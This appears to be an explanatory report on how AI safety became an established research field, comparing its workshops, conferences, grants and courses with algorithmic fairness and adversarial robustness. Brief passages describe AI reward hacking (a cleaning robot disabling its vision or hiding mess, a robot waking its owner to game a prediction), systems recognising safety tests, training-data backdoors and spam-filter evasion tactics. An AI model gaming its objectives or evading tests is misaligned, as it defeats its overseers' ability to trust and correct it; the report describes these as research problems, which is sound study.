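# How AI safety's growth as a research field compares with fairness and robustness

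## What it means for a research field to become established

AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI systems through misalignment, misuse or loss of control. It began as a small literature on the long-term risks of machine intelligence and now has its own workshops, funders, university centres and government institutes. Two neighbouring areas of machine-learning research, algorithmic fairness and adversarial robustness, gained many of the same kinds of support over roughly the same years, so comparing when each area gained them helps show how fast AI safety has grown. This comparison requires distinguishing the three areas and counting the same events in each.

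### Four research areas and their blurred edges

A typical AI safety problem is that a chatbot might help a novice make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. The robot might disable its own vision and collect the full reward in a dirty office, meeting its written objective even though its designers wanted the office clean.

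Algorithmic fairness is research on discrimination and unequal treatment by automated systems. If a firm's past hiring decisions favoured men, a model trained on them may score women below equally qualified men, even if nobody at the firm asked for that. Researchers often group fairness with accountability and transparency. All three are part of AI ethics, a wider area that also includes privacy and social harm.

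Adversarial robustness research studies how to keep models working when someone alters their inputs to fool them, as when a criminal tries to trick a face-recognition system. Testing a model's robustness starts from a "threat model", a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers construct inputs that make the model fail, then train the model to handle them.

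Researchers disagree about the boundaries between these areas. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They document that researchers and organisations tend to reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, and they argue against this usage. They prefer a definition that covers any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most work on bias and privacy. They argue for this partly because a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers count as experts when governments ask for advice.

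That may be a good reason to prefer the broad definition in policy, but the broad definition works poorly for comparing growth, because AI safety would then include most of the field it is being compared with. The narrower definition keeps fairness separate. Robustness is harder to separate, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among AI safety's technical topics, and a paper on stopping users from talking a chatbot out of its safeguards could reasonably count under either heading. Any count of papers or money therefore depends on the definition used.

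### Agreement on problems, and places to work on them

Institutionalization is sociologists' term for the process by which a research topic gains lasting venues, money, posts, teaching and official recognition. In 1974 the sociologist Richard Whitley distinguished two kinds. Cognitive institutionalization is agreement among researchers about their concepts, problems and methods. Social institutionalization is the organised structure around the work, such as posts, meetings and funding. According to Bazi and Silveira (2007), in *Constituição e institucionalização da ciência*, Whitley thought the two depend on each other, so that progress or stagnation in one brings the same in the other. Bazi and Silveira themselves infer that the two rise in direct proportion.

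AI safety fits that stronger claim badly. By 2025 it had grant-makers and influence with policymakers, yet its researchers still had no settled view of what the field covered. Perhaps agreement on a few specific problems is enough, or perhaps outside money can let the social side of a field develop ahead of the cognitive side, at least for a while. Either way, the social side is more practical to track because posts and venues have dates, which agreement mostly lacks. Fleck, Duller and Karády (2019), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the human sciences, also argue on principle that analysing how disciplines are organised is more fruitful than studying ideas directly.

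A more detailed picture of early growth comes from Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, a study of the "phage group", biologists whose work helped to found molecular biology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the four stages of the model:

- **Normal stage.** A few scientists come to see a problem the same way. They have little organisation and train no groups of students.
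- **Network stage.** Pairs and threes talk regularly and recruit one another. A successful network eventually writes a statement of its programme.
- **Cluster stage.** The group becomes conscious of itself, often acquires a name, and gathers around key figures at one or a few institutions. It normally includes at least three researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students.
- **Specialty stage.** Institutions regularly train and recruit people into roles that they define as belonging to the field.

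Most groups never reach the last stage. AI safety matches parts of the sequence quite closely. *Concrete Problems* looks a lot like a programme statement, and Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe something like a cluster, which its members built largely online through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the same ethnography as describing close-knit networks with a shared jargon.

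The match should not carry too much weight because, as Harvey points out, Mullins supported the general model with only a few unsystematic illustrations and did not analyse how money reaches scientists. Leaving out funding is a large omission for a field that philanthropists deliberately set out to grow.

### What funders have tried

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for its own work on risks from advanced AI. His main finding was that funders have tried most of the obvious ways of building an academic field, and that these often work. They include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals.

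Muehlhauser examined bioethics more thoroughly than his other cases. The Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, opened in 1969 with substantial support from the Rockefeller Foundation. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Both outlasted their first grants. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser puts the funders' spending at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The funders were also lucky that American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics. When government commissions and courts needed experts, and medical schools needed a textbook, the bioethicists had both ready.

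In law and economics, a single organiser, Henry Manne, ran training seminars that 40 percent of federal judges had attended by 1990. By contrast, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology stayed small. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work. They also disparaged researchers in the neighbouring fields of cryobiology and chemistry, who shut them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Neoliberalism succeeded through a patient academic strategy, but its ideas also suited wealthy backers, and few young fields can count on that advantage.

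These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Muehlhauser chose them partly for their similarity to AI risk research as of mid-2016, and most of the write-ups, apart from the one on bioethics, are quick impressions. The study is better evidence of what to look for as a field becomes established than of how long that should take.

### Seven milestones

There is no agreed checklist for deciding when a field has become established. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, describe a typical path from scattered researchers, through denser networks, to professional associations, conferences, journals and, rarely, a new discipline. They also note that scholars have not agreed on a vocabulary for what they study. The philosopher Mario Bunge held that a science needs courses, professional bodies, funding agencies, journals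 and meetings, among other things, and that anything lacking even one required element is a pseudoscience.

Fleck and Karády (2020) compiled the fullest list of indicators, which also allows the most gaps, in *Handbook of Indicators of Institutionalization of Academic Disciplines in SSH*. They compiled it for INTERCO-SSH, an EU-funded project on seven disciplines in the social sciences and humanities (SSH) since 1945. The list has five pillars (research, teaching, output, people and recognition), with funding running across all of them. National teams were to look for the first departments, professors, journals and associations in each discipline. But INTERCO-SSH called the framework "maximalist", did not expect any country to fill it in completely, and held that nobody can define in advance which milestones are important.

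The seven milestones below are a selection from these sources, fitted to a young area of computer science.

| Milestone | What to date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring workshop | First workshop on the topic, and whether it came back | Muehlhauser; the network stage in Mullins |
| Dedicated conference or journal | First meeting or issue under the field's own name | Hackett and colleagues; INTERCO-SSH |
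| Share of mainstream papers | Yearly percentage at the main machine-learning conferences | The output pillar in INTERCO-SSH |
| Public grant programme | First government call for proposals on the topic | Funding in INTERCO-SSH; Muehlhauser |
| University centre | Opening of the first centre | The bioethics case in Muehlhauser |
| Course and textbook | First course; first book written for students | The specialty stage in Mullins; bioethics again |
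| Government body | First public institute with the topic as its task | Bioethics commissions in Muehlhauser |

A field's share of papers is a level with no natural first date, so the fair comparison is between fields at the same age. The government body row has the least support in the sociological literature, which mostly treats the state as a source of money and rules. The list includes it because a permanent public institute gives a field both official recognition and jobs. The list also omits the forums and prize competitions through which much of AI safety's early community formed, so it will tend to date the field's growth too late.

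In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article earns the credit, but computer science largely reverses this. Its leading conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest as finished work, on a yearly cycle that suits a subject in which results age quickly. In machine learning the main outlets are three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a paper at one of them can make a career, much as an article in a top journal can in biology. Counting conference papers is consistent with the handbook, since INTERCO-SSH asked its teams to find out which kind of publication had the highest reputation in each discipline.

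A workshop is a smaller event, usually about a day of talks attached to one of these conferences, with lighter review. A field can go for years with only workshops. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety had no independent conference in early 2021, although the larger conferences regularly hosted safety workshops by then.

First dates alone can mislead, because a workshop may be held only once. Each milestone therefore needs two entries: when it first occurred, and whether it was sustained, meaning it was still recurring or funded three years later. INTERCO-SSH similarly asked for the years each journal began and ended. As of December 2026, no milestone first reached after December 2023 can have passed the three-year test. Passing also doesn't prove much about growth. Cryonics, for example, remains tiny even though it has kept going since the 1960s, largely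 on philanthropists' money.

### When AI safety began

The earliest serious candidate for AI safety's starting point is the founding in 2000 of the organisation later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The next is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote on the same danger in the 2000s, and credits *Concrete Problems* with turning their philosophical concerns into a technical agenda.

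That paper, from 2016, is the third candidate. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they addressed other machine-learning researchers in their own terms. They defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and split it into five problems:

- **Negative side effects.** The cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that gets the job done faster.
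- **Reward hacking.** It covers a mess with something it cannot see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** It must tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones while rarely being able to ask the owner.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping, and must not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office and now works on a factory floor.

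In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and said that doing so could make discussion speculative and imprecise. This looks like the opposite of the approach to a neighbouring science that Muehlhauser describes in his account of cryonics. The paper listed fairness, security and deliberate abuse as related problems outside its main subject, whereas misuse is now part of AI safety.

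The fourth candidate is the first AI safety workshops, also in 2016, and this report mainly measures the field's growth from them. A book or paper appears only once, so it cannot be sustained in the sense used above. An institute can be, and MIRI was still publishing in 2016, but Amodei and colleagues observed that it had not focused much on applications to modern machine learning. MIRI also didn't need the consent of anyone outside its own circle. According to Bazi and Silveira, a science's own community can constitute it, but institutionalization also requires recognition by other scientific communities. A workshop at an established conference needs at least a little of this recognition, because the conference's organisers have to accept it. Fairness and robustness also had first workshops, so the growth of all three fields can be measured from the same kind of event.

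A late start date can make AI safety's later growth look fast. Choosing between 2014 and 2016 makes little difference, but starting in 2000 instead of 2016 would add sixteen years to the field's age at every milestone. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the substantial formalization of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s and traces both to older roots, including a long tradition of research on the social effects of algorithms. A comparison that includes AI safety's early history should therefore include that of fairness too.

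## How long fairness and robustness research took

The beginnings of fairness and robustness research are hard to date. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces research on fairness in human decisions to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the first known case of bias in a hand-written program to 1986. Fairness research on systems that learn from data is much younger. Lenders and Oloo reviewed 1,570 papers in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) and put the field's age at about 15 years, which means it started around 2009. Robustness research on such systems began a few years earlier, with work on fooling spam filters. Each field's first workshop is easier to date, although there are two candidates for it in each case.

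### From FAT/ML to FAccT

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day NeurIPS workshop in Montreal called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML). They presented it as a response to a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this. Among other things, they wanted to know how to remove a classifier's discriminatory biases while keeping it accurate, and what a formal definition of fairness should require.

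In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), the blogger mathbabe was delighted that the workshop had happened at all, and recalled hardly anyone thinking about these questions in 2011. A few data-mining researchers had already started on them by then. Toon Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė organised a half-day workshop on discrimination and privacy for ICDM (2012), a data-mining conference. The workshop's first talk was about detecting gender discrimination in project funding. A call for papers, PRIVACY Forum's *IEEE ICDM 2012 International Workshop on Discrimination and Privacy-Aware Data Mining* (2012), lists the workshop for 10 December 2012 in Brussels.

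FAT/ML was not strictly the first fairness workshop, but it is the more natural place to start because the field's main conference, FAT*, grew out of it. FAT* first took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, three years and two months after the first FAT/ML and five years and two months after the Brussels workshop.

A few weeks before the conference now called ACM FAccT, its organisers said in a press release that they expected over 450 people, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Barocas was general chair. Philanthropic grants and companies including Google and Facebook funded the conference. The organisers also credited FAT/ML with "over four years" of activity, although it had been running for barely three, so even dates from organisers need checking.

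The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's largest professional society, in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting. The milestone dates to 2018, when the conference first met, although a search for the new name alone would suggest 2021.

Both the workshop and the conference lasted. The workshop held its fifth edition in Stockholm in July 2018 (FAT/ML, 2018), and FAccT met for the ninth time in Montréal in June 2026. According to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), the conference received a record 985 papers, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. That is about 19 times as many accepted papers as in 2018. The next meeting is due in June 2027.

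Only part of this growth is in fairness research. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted the conference's first 224 papers by topic and found that fairness and machine learning dominated, leaving less room for wider questions about governing AI. The organisers have since described the conference as a "big tent". The largest group of papers in 2026, with 115, was about evaluating systems, which can mean testing for bias, privacy or safety. For 2027, ACM FAccT lists sociotechnical approaches to AI safety among its topics but rules out work on purely hypothetical concerns. Some AI safety research would qualify and some would not, so a 2027 FAccT paper could be evidence of growth in either fairness or AI safety.

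### Three rounds of grants for fairness

In March 2019, four years and three months after the first FAT/ML, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of American computer science, announced a fairness programme with Amazon (ETCentric, *Amazon, National Science Foundation to Further AI Fairness*, 27 March 2019). Amazon and NSF each committed up to $10 million over three years. Amazon had no vote on the winners. Henry Kautz, whose NSF division ran the programme, told Nextgov that NSF chose them through its usual peer review (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*).

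The first call, from NSF (2019), offered an expected $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years each. In the last call, NSF (2021) planned to spread the same sum over ten to twelve smaller projects. NSF made awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 13 projects chosen in the final round were to share up to $9.5 million. One studied risk scores in juvenile justice, and another aimed to make speech recognition work for more kinds of speaker. Programme totals calculated from NSF's public award records will be too low because, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, those budgets leave out Amazon's share.

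NSF has archived the calls, the last of which was in 2021. The programme only narrowly counts as sustained under the three-year test: it stopped taking applications after 29 months but was still making awards in 2022. It probably ended because NSF and Amazon had planned it to last three years, not because researchers lost interest. Kautz told Nextgov in 2021 that the response to the calls had been growing.

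Kautz said NSF had already been funding fairness research "for some time" before March 2019. That year, researchers became able to apply to a programme with fairness in its name, instead of presenting the same project as general computer science.

Teaching began before the conference did. A reading list on GitHub includes a University of Utah course on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning from autumn 2016, less than two years after the first FAT/ML workshop. MIT Press did not publish the main textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, until 2023. Barocas and Hardt, who had organised that workshop, wrote it with Arvind Narayanan.

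### Robustness began with spam

Many researchers date adversarial robustness from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper that Szegedy and colleagues posted in December 2013. The team took images that a neural network could recognise and found changes, too slight for a person to see, that made the network give almost any answer they chose. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

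It was surprising that a tiny change to the pixels could fool a network, because such a change cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and a network that has really learned to recognise objects ought to ignore it. Also surprisingly, the same altered images often fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different training data. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare an attack on one model and use it against another.

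*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004 and argues that the usual starting date is a misconception. In that year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed how to beat spam filters that were linear classifiers. In its simplest form, such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who knows this can easily misspell the words with high weights, so that they no longer count, or add innocent words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. The message stays readable either way. Biggio and Roli consider these the first adversarial examples, nine years before the paper that named them.

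By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had sorted the possible attacks into types. The most important division is between attacks on a finished model, as with the misspelled spam, and attacks on its training data, now usually called poisoning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues later used this classification to plan attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter.

Biggio and Roli had worked on such attacks before 2014, so they have some stake in an early date. But their case rests partly on events that anyone can check. The most useful one for comparison is a NeurIPS workshop held in December 2007, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. In the abstract, its organisers proposed to look for problems and solutions common to different security applications, and to ask whether machine learning could work well at all when someone was trying to defeat it. They also hoped to interest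 more machine-learning researchers in security.

Chan and Lippmann (2006) mention two earlier workshops, from 2003 and 2004, on using machine learning to detect attacks on computers. The 2007 workshop is the better match for FAT/ML because it was about attacks on machine learning itself. A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed in 2010. Its call for papers described the 2007 workshop as an initial discussion of adversarial learning and encouraged the workshop's participants to submit.

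The subject then gained a regular workshop at a security conference. The first Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec) met on 27 October 2008. dblp's contents list for the *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* includes a position paper on open problems in the security of learning, alongside work on CAPTCHAs and privacy settings. AISec has met every year since, reaching its 18th edition in October 2025. The programme for that edition, AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), included several papers on manipulating chatbots through their prompts.

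Dating the start to 2007 is problematic because many of the researchers who took up adversarial examples after 2013 knew little of this history. Biggio and Roli complain that these researchers were rediscovering known phenomena. If this was in effect a second field, its first workshop came later. A list of related events from BANDS, a 2023 workshop on the topic, goes back only to Machine Learning and Computer Security at NeurIPS 2017. That workshop's *Call for Papers* covered adversarial examples, poisoned training data and stolen models. By then, more than 150 papers on adversarial examples had appeared online in two years.

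### GARD and SaTML

The US military's research agency, DARPA, announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme on 6 February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a stop sign with a few visual alterations. A person would still stop, but a self-driving car's model misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences worked only against the attacks they were designed for. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack, a theory of why they worked, and a testbed to evaluate them. It planned to begin with images and move on to video and audio.

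GARD's most visible legacy is a set of shared public tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a platform for repeatable tests of defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are physical patterns that confuse object detectors. It also includes deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise on. DARPA does not give a closing date there, so the three-year test is difficult to apply, though tools that others can keep using may matter more than whether the grants continued.

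A stand-alone conference came last, when the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023. *NSF Student Travel Grant for 2023 IEEE Conference*, the record of Penn State's $15,000 grant to help 15 graduate students attend, describes SaTML as the first stand-alone conference on the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems. The description looks fair, although grant applicants have good reason to stress novelty, because AISec and the NeurIPS events were all attached to larger meetings.

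SaTML has met every year since. dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* lists meetings in Toronto in 2024 and Copenhagen in 2025. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) gives the fourth meeting as 23–25 March 2026 at the Technical University of Munich, about six weeks past the three-year mark. Like FAccT, SaTML is broader than the field it stands for here, since IEEE invited papers on privacy and fairness as well as security.

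### The dates side by side

The table gives two figures for each wait because each field has two possible starting points. For fairness, the first figure is measured from FAT/ML and the second from the 2012 event in Brussels. For robustness, the first is measured from the 2007 NeurIPS workshop and the second from NeurIPS 2017.

| Field and milestone | First occurrence | Wait from main start | Wait from other start | Sustained? |
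|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: workshop (FAT/ML) | December 2014 | – | 2 years | Yes; fifth edition in July 2018 |
| Fairness: early course (Utah) | Autumn 2016 | Under 2 years | Under 4 years | Known only as a single occurrence |
| Fairness: conference (FAT*, now FAccT) | February 2018 | 3 years 2 months | 5 years 2 months | Yes; ninth edition in June 2026 |
| Fairness: public grants (NSF–Amazon) | March 2019 | 4 years 3 months | 6 years 3 months | Narrowly; last awards in 2022 |
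| Fairness: main textbook | 2023 | About 9 years | About 11 years | Single publication |
| Robustness: workshop (NeurIPS) | December 2007 | – | – | Yes, through AISec, yearly from 2008 to 2025 |
| Robustness: public grants (GARD) | February 2019 | 11 years 2 months | 1 year 2 months | Unclear; tools still public |
| Robustness: conference (SaTML) | February 2023 | 15 years 2 months | 5 years 2 months | Yes; fourth edition in March 2026 |

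Robustness took almost five times as long as fairness to get its own conference if we count from the main start dates, and exactly as long if we count from the other start dates. The true difference is probably somewhere in between, but fairness didn't take longer under any combination of these dates.

For robustness, 2007 is the more consistent starting date. The workshop that year was on the right subject and at an established conference, and the same kind of event marks the start of AI safety in 2016. The later date better shows how quickly researchers organise once a problem affects the technology everyone is using. Spam filters were a niche, whereas neural networks were at the centre of machine learning by 2017.

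Robustness researchers may also have had less need for their own conference. Their basic question, whether a small change to an input can alter a model's output, is easy to state mathematically and test on standard datasets, which suits the main machine-learning conferences. BANDS lists eight related workshops at machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, before SaTML existed. Fairness researchers wanted to involve lawyers and social scientists, who had little reason to attend NeurIPS or publish there. FAccT still lets authors present a paper without putting it in the proceedings, so that they can later submit it to a law review or journal. How soon a field starts its own conference can therefore reflect how poorly it fits into existing ones.

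NSF and DARPA announced their grant programmes within seven weeks of each other, although one field was four years past its first workshop and the other eleven. The timing suggests that the funders were responding more to the spread of machine learning in the late 2010s than to how well organised either group of researchers had become. If so, a field that started later would be likely to receive dedicated public money at a younger age, because governments were already paying attention to AI. Two American programmes are a small sample, however, and there may have been earlier ones elsewhere.

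## Safety workshops, conferences and journals since 2016

AI safety's first workshop at a main machine-learning conference was Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford organised it with Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Adrian Weller and MIRI researchers Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Amodei and four others, who posted it the same month. The field has since gained several workshop series, a conference track, a conference and the beginnings of a journal, and the date of its first dedicated venue depends on which of these counts.

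### Safety presented as reliability

In *CfP* (2016), Steinhardt asked how people could be confident that a system that had performed well would keep doing so when its inputs changed. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, and he didn't mention superintelligence. The closest he came to MIRI's concerns was a hope that AI systems would be "robust and beneficial in the long run".

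His question was largely about what *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift, which can affect weak and powerful systems alike. A self-driving car can fail on a road unlike any in its training data. A much more capable system could fail for the same reason with worse results, since it might reach situations that nobody could test, and people might not notice that anything was wrong.

Steinhardt's three headings could include both kinds of failure. Under robustness, he wanted systems that recognise bad inputs and respond cautiously. Under adaptation, he raised the extreme case of a new environment that has nothing in common with the training data. Under monitoring, he asked how people could judge for themselves whether a large system was still working, and how they could step in if it was not. This last question is close to the problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems*.

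NeurIPS hosted the next edition in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. In a new *CfP* (2016), Steinhardt and his co-organisers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Duvenaud, Weller and Liang, added value learning, a central problem in alignment, to the topics. They asked how a system could learn what its users care about, and how it should act while it is still unsure. The conference's own page, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, does not mention value learning and gives the aim as strengthening "reliability engineering". The organisers may simply have written that summary earlier.

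The Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) sponsored the event. CSER described it quite differently, as a workshop of 29 AI safety papers. It said that regular workshops like this "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also noted in a report on the conference that the workshop had covered long-term safety problems.

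So the organisers presented the papers as reliability engineering in the conference programme, while a sponsor described them as AI safety. The organisers were hardly hiding anything, since they named the sponsors in the call. Machine-learning researchers could work on reliability without first accepting an argument about superintelligence, which made reliability a good way to reach people who would have ignored a workshop on existential risk.

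The workshop ran again at ICML 2017, apparently for the last time under that name. According to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers kept the reliability theme and put more weight on how people use and monitor AI.

### Who came to the workshops

The next workshop of this kind, ICLR's Safe Machine Learning, had safety in its title. It took place in 2019, the first year ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics. A passage in *Safe Machine Learning* on adapting to new environments repeats Steinhardt's NeurIPS call from the earlier series almost word for word.

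*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), written by one of the workshop's co-organisers, describes bringing together researchers on near-term and long-term safety as a main goal of the workshop. The organisers divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). They placed fairness under specification, along with reward hacking.

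About 100 people attended. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples and only five about long-term safety or value alignment. Krakovna attributed this to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. One of the five alignment papers, by Krueger and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make the prediction easier by waking its owner early, which would improve its score by changing the situation it was supposed only to predict.

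Presenting safety broadly attracted mainstream researchers, but most of them brought the work they were already doing. Panellists pointed out that a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function, so research on robustness might help with alignment. They also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough. The early safety workshops were also largely robustness workshops, which makes it harder to say when the safety field began.

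### SafeAI and AISafety

Two other series began in 2019 and lasted longer. SafeAI was a workshop at one of the largest general AI conferences, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Huáscar Espinoza of the French research agency CEA, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and three colleagues edited the first volume of papers, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*. According to CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, researchers presented 22 papers in Honolulu on 27 January. An IBM team won the best paper award for a way to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. One of the other candidates was an invited talk by Peter Eckersley on why an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not have a utility function.

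Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, wanted to consider short-term and long-term safety together, along with ethical and legal questions. They told participants the community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. In practice this left the boundaries very loose. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists a single session for bias, fairness and value alignment.

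Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, reported that the fifth SafeAI workshop, held in February 2023, received 48 submissions and accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters. The programme included a panel on AGI and alignment with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a talk on driverless regional trains.

Many of the same people ran AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), starting in Macao in August 2019. dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* lists published proceedings for every edition from 2019 to 2023, when the workshop merged for the year with one on safe reinforcement learning. Both series pass the three-year test, and both published their papers free online, which gave authors something to cite.

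AISafety was much smaller by August 2024, when it received 11 submissions and accepted eight (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*). The accepted papers covered topics such as hardware errors in object detectors and mislabelled training data, and none was about systems with the wrong goals. A keynote speaker discussed certifying AI in aircraft. These topics are closer to traditional safety engineering than to AI safety as defined here. Interest in AI safety was not falling in 2024, so alignment researchers were probably taking their work elsewhere.

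### Later workshops

ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on security and safety on 7 May 2021. *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, presents it as a first attempt to bring the two communities together, although Safe Machine Learning had a similar aim two years earlier. The 2021 programme listed about 50 papers, mostly on attacks and defences. The organisers' example of a safety requirement was that self-driving cars should not hit pedestrians.

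Informal gatherings grew larger than the 2019 workshop. Tamirisa and Bharathi wrote in *ML Safety Social* that similar events at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 had attracted 150–300 people each. They expected at least 150 at ICLR in April 2025. These events offered a panel, drinks and conversation, but no papers.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a separate series of Alignment Workshops. Its *London Alignment Workshop* was held on 2–3 March 2026, after earlier meetings in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. The organisers described their subject as the risks of AGI, without the caution shown in 2016. Krakovna was on the programme committee.

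AAAI has also continued to host smaller events, including a March 2025 workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, which MLCommons described, and a symposium on trustworthiness and risk assessment. In *Call for Contributions* (2026), Goel announced the symposium's third edition for November 2026.

### From a robustness track to an alignment track

A conference track gives a subject more standing than a workshop does. It has its own chairs and reviewing criteria, and its papers go into the conference's main proceedings. AAAI introduced a track on safe and robust AI for its February 2023 conference. The *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* listed mostly topics in robustness, safe control and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). AAAI renamed the track Safe, Robust and Responsible AI for 2024. That year's papers included one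 on detecting malicious web addresses and another on attacking models of three-dimensional scenes (AAAI, 2024).

AAAI's alignment track first ran in Philadelphia from 25 February to 4 March 2025, and its papers fill 586 pages of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). At eight or nine pages each, that would be roughly 65 to 75 papers. The track ran again in Singapore in January 2026, and a third is announced for February 2027 (AAAI, 2026).

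AAAI (2025) wanted the track to place alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Value alignment is the first topic listed for both 2026 and 2027, but was not mentioned in the conference summary of the 2016 NeurIPS workshop. Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise that workshop, has co-chaired the track in both years. For 2027 the chairs replaced the general topic of superintelligence with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research. They also ask what happens to safety tests when a system can recognise it is being tested.

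AAAI may be unusual among the large general conferences in having a special track on safety. IJCAI had four special tracks in 2025, according to AIhub's *What's coming up at #IJCAI2025* (2025), and none was about safety.

### The IASEAI conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs the clearest candidate for a stand-alone safety conference. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* dates the association to 2024 and names Russell as its president. According to ICT4Peace, which took part, the association held its first conference on 6–7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, shortly before the French government's AI Action Summit.

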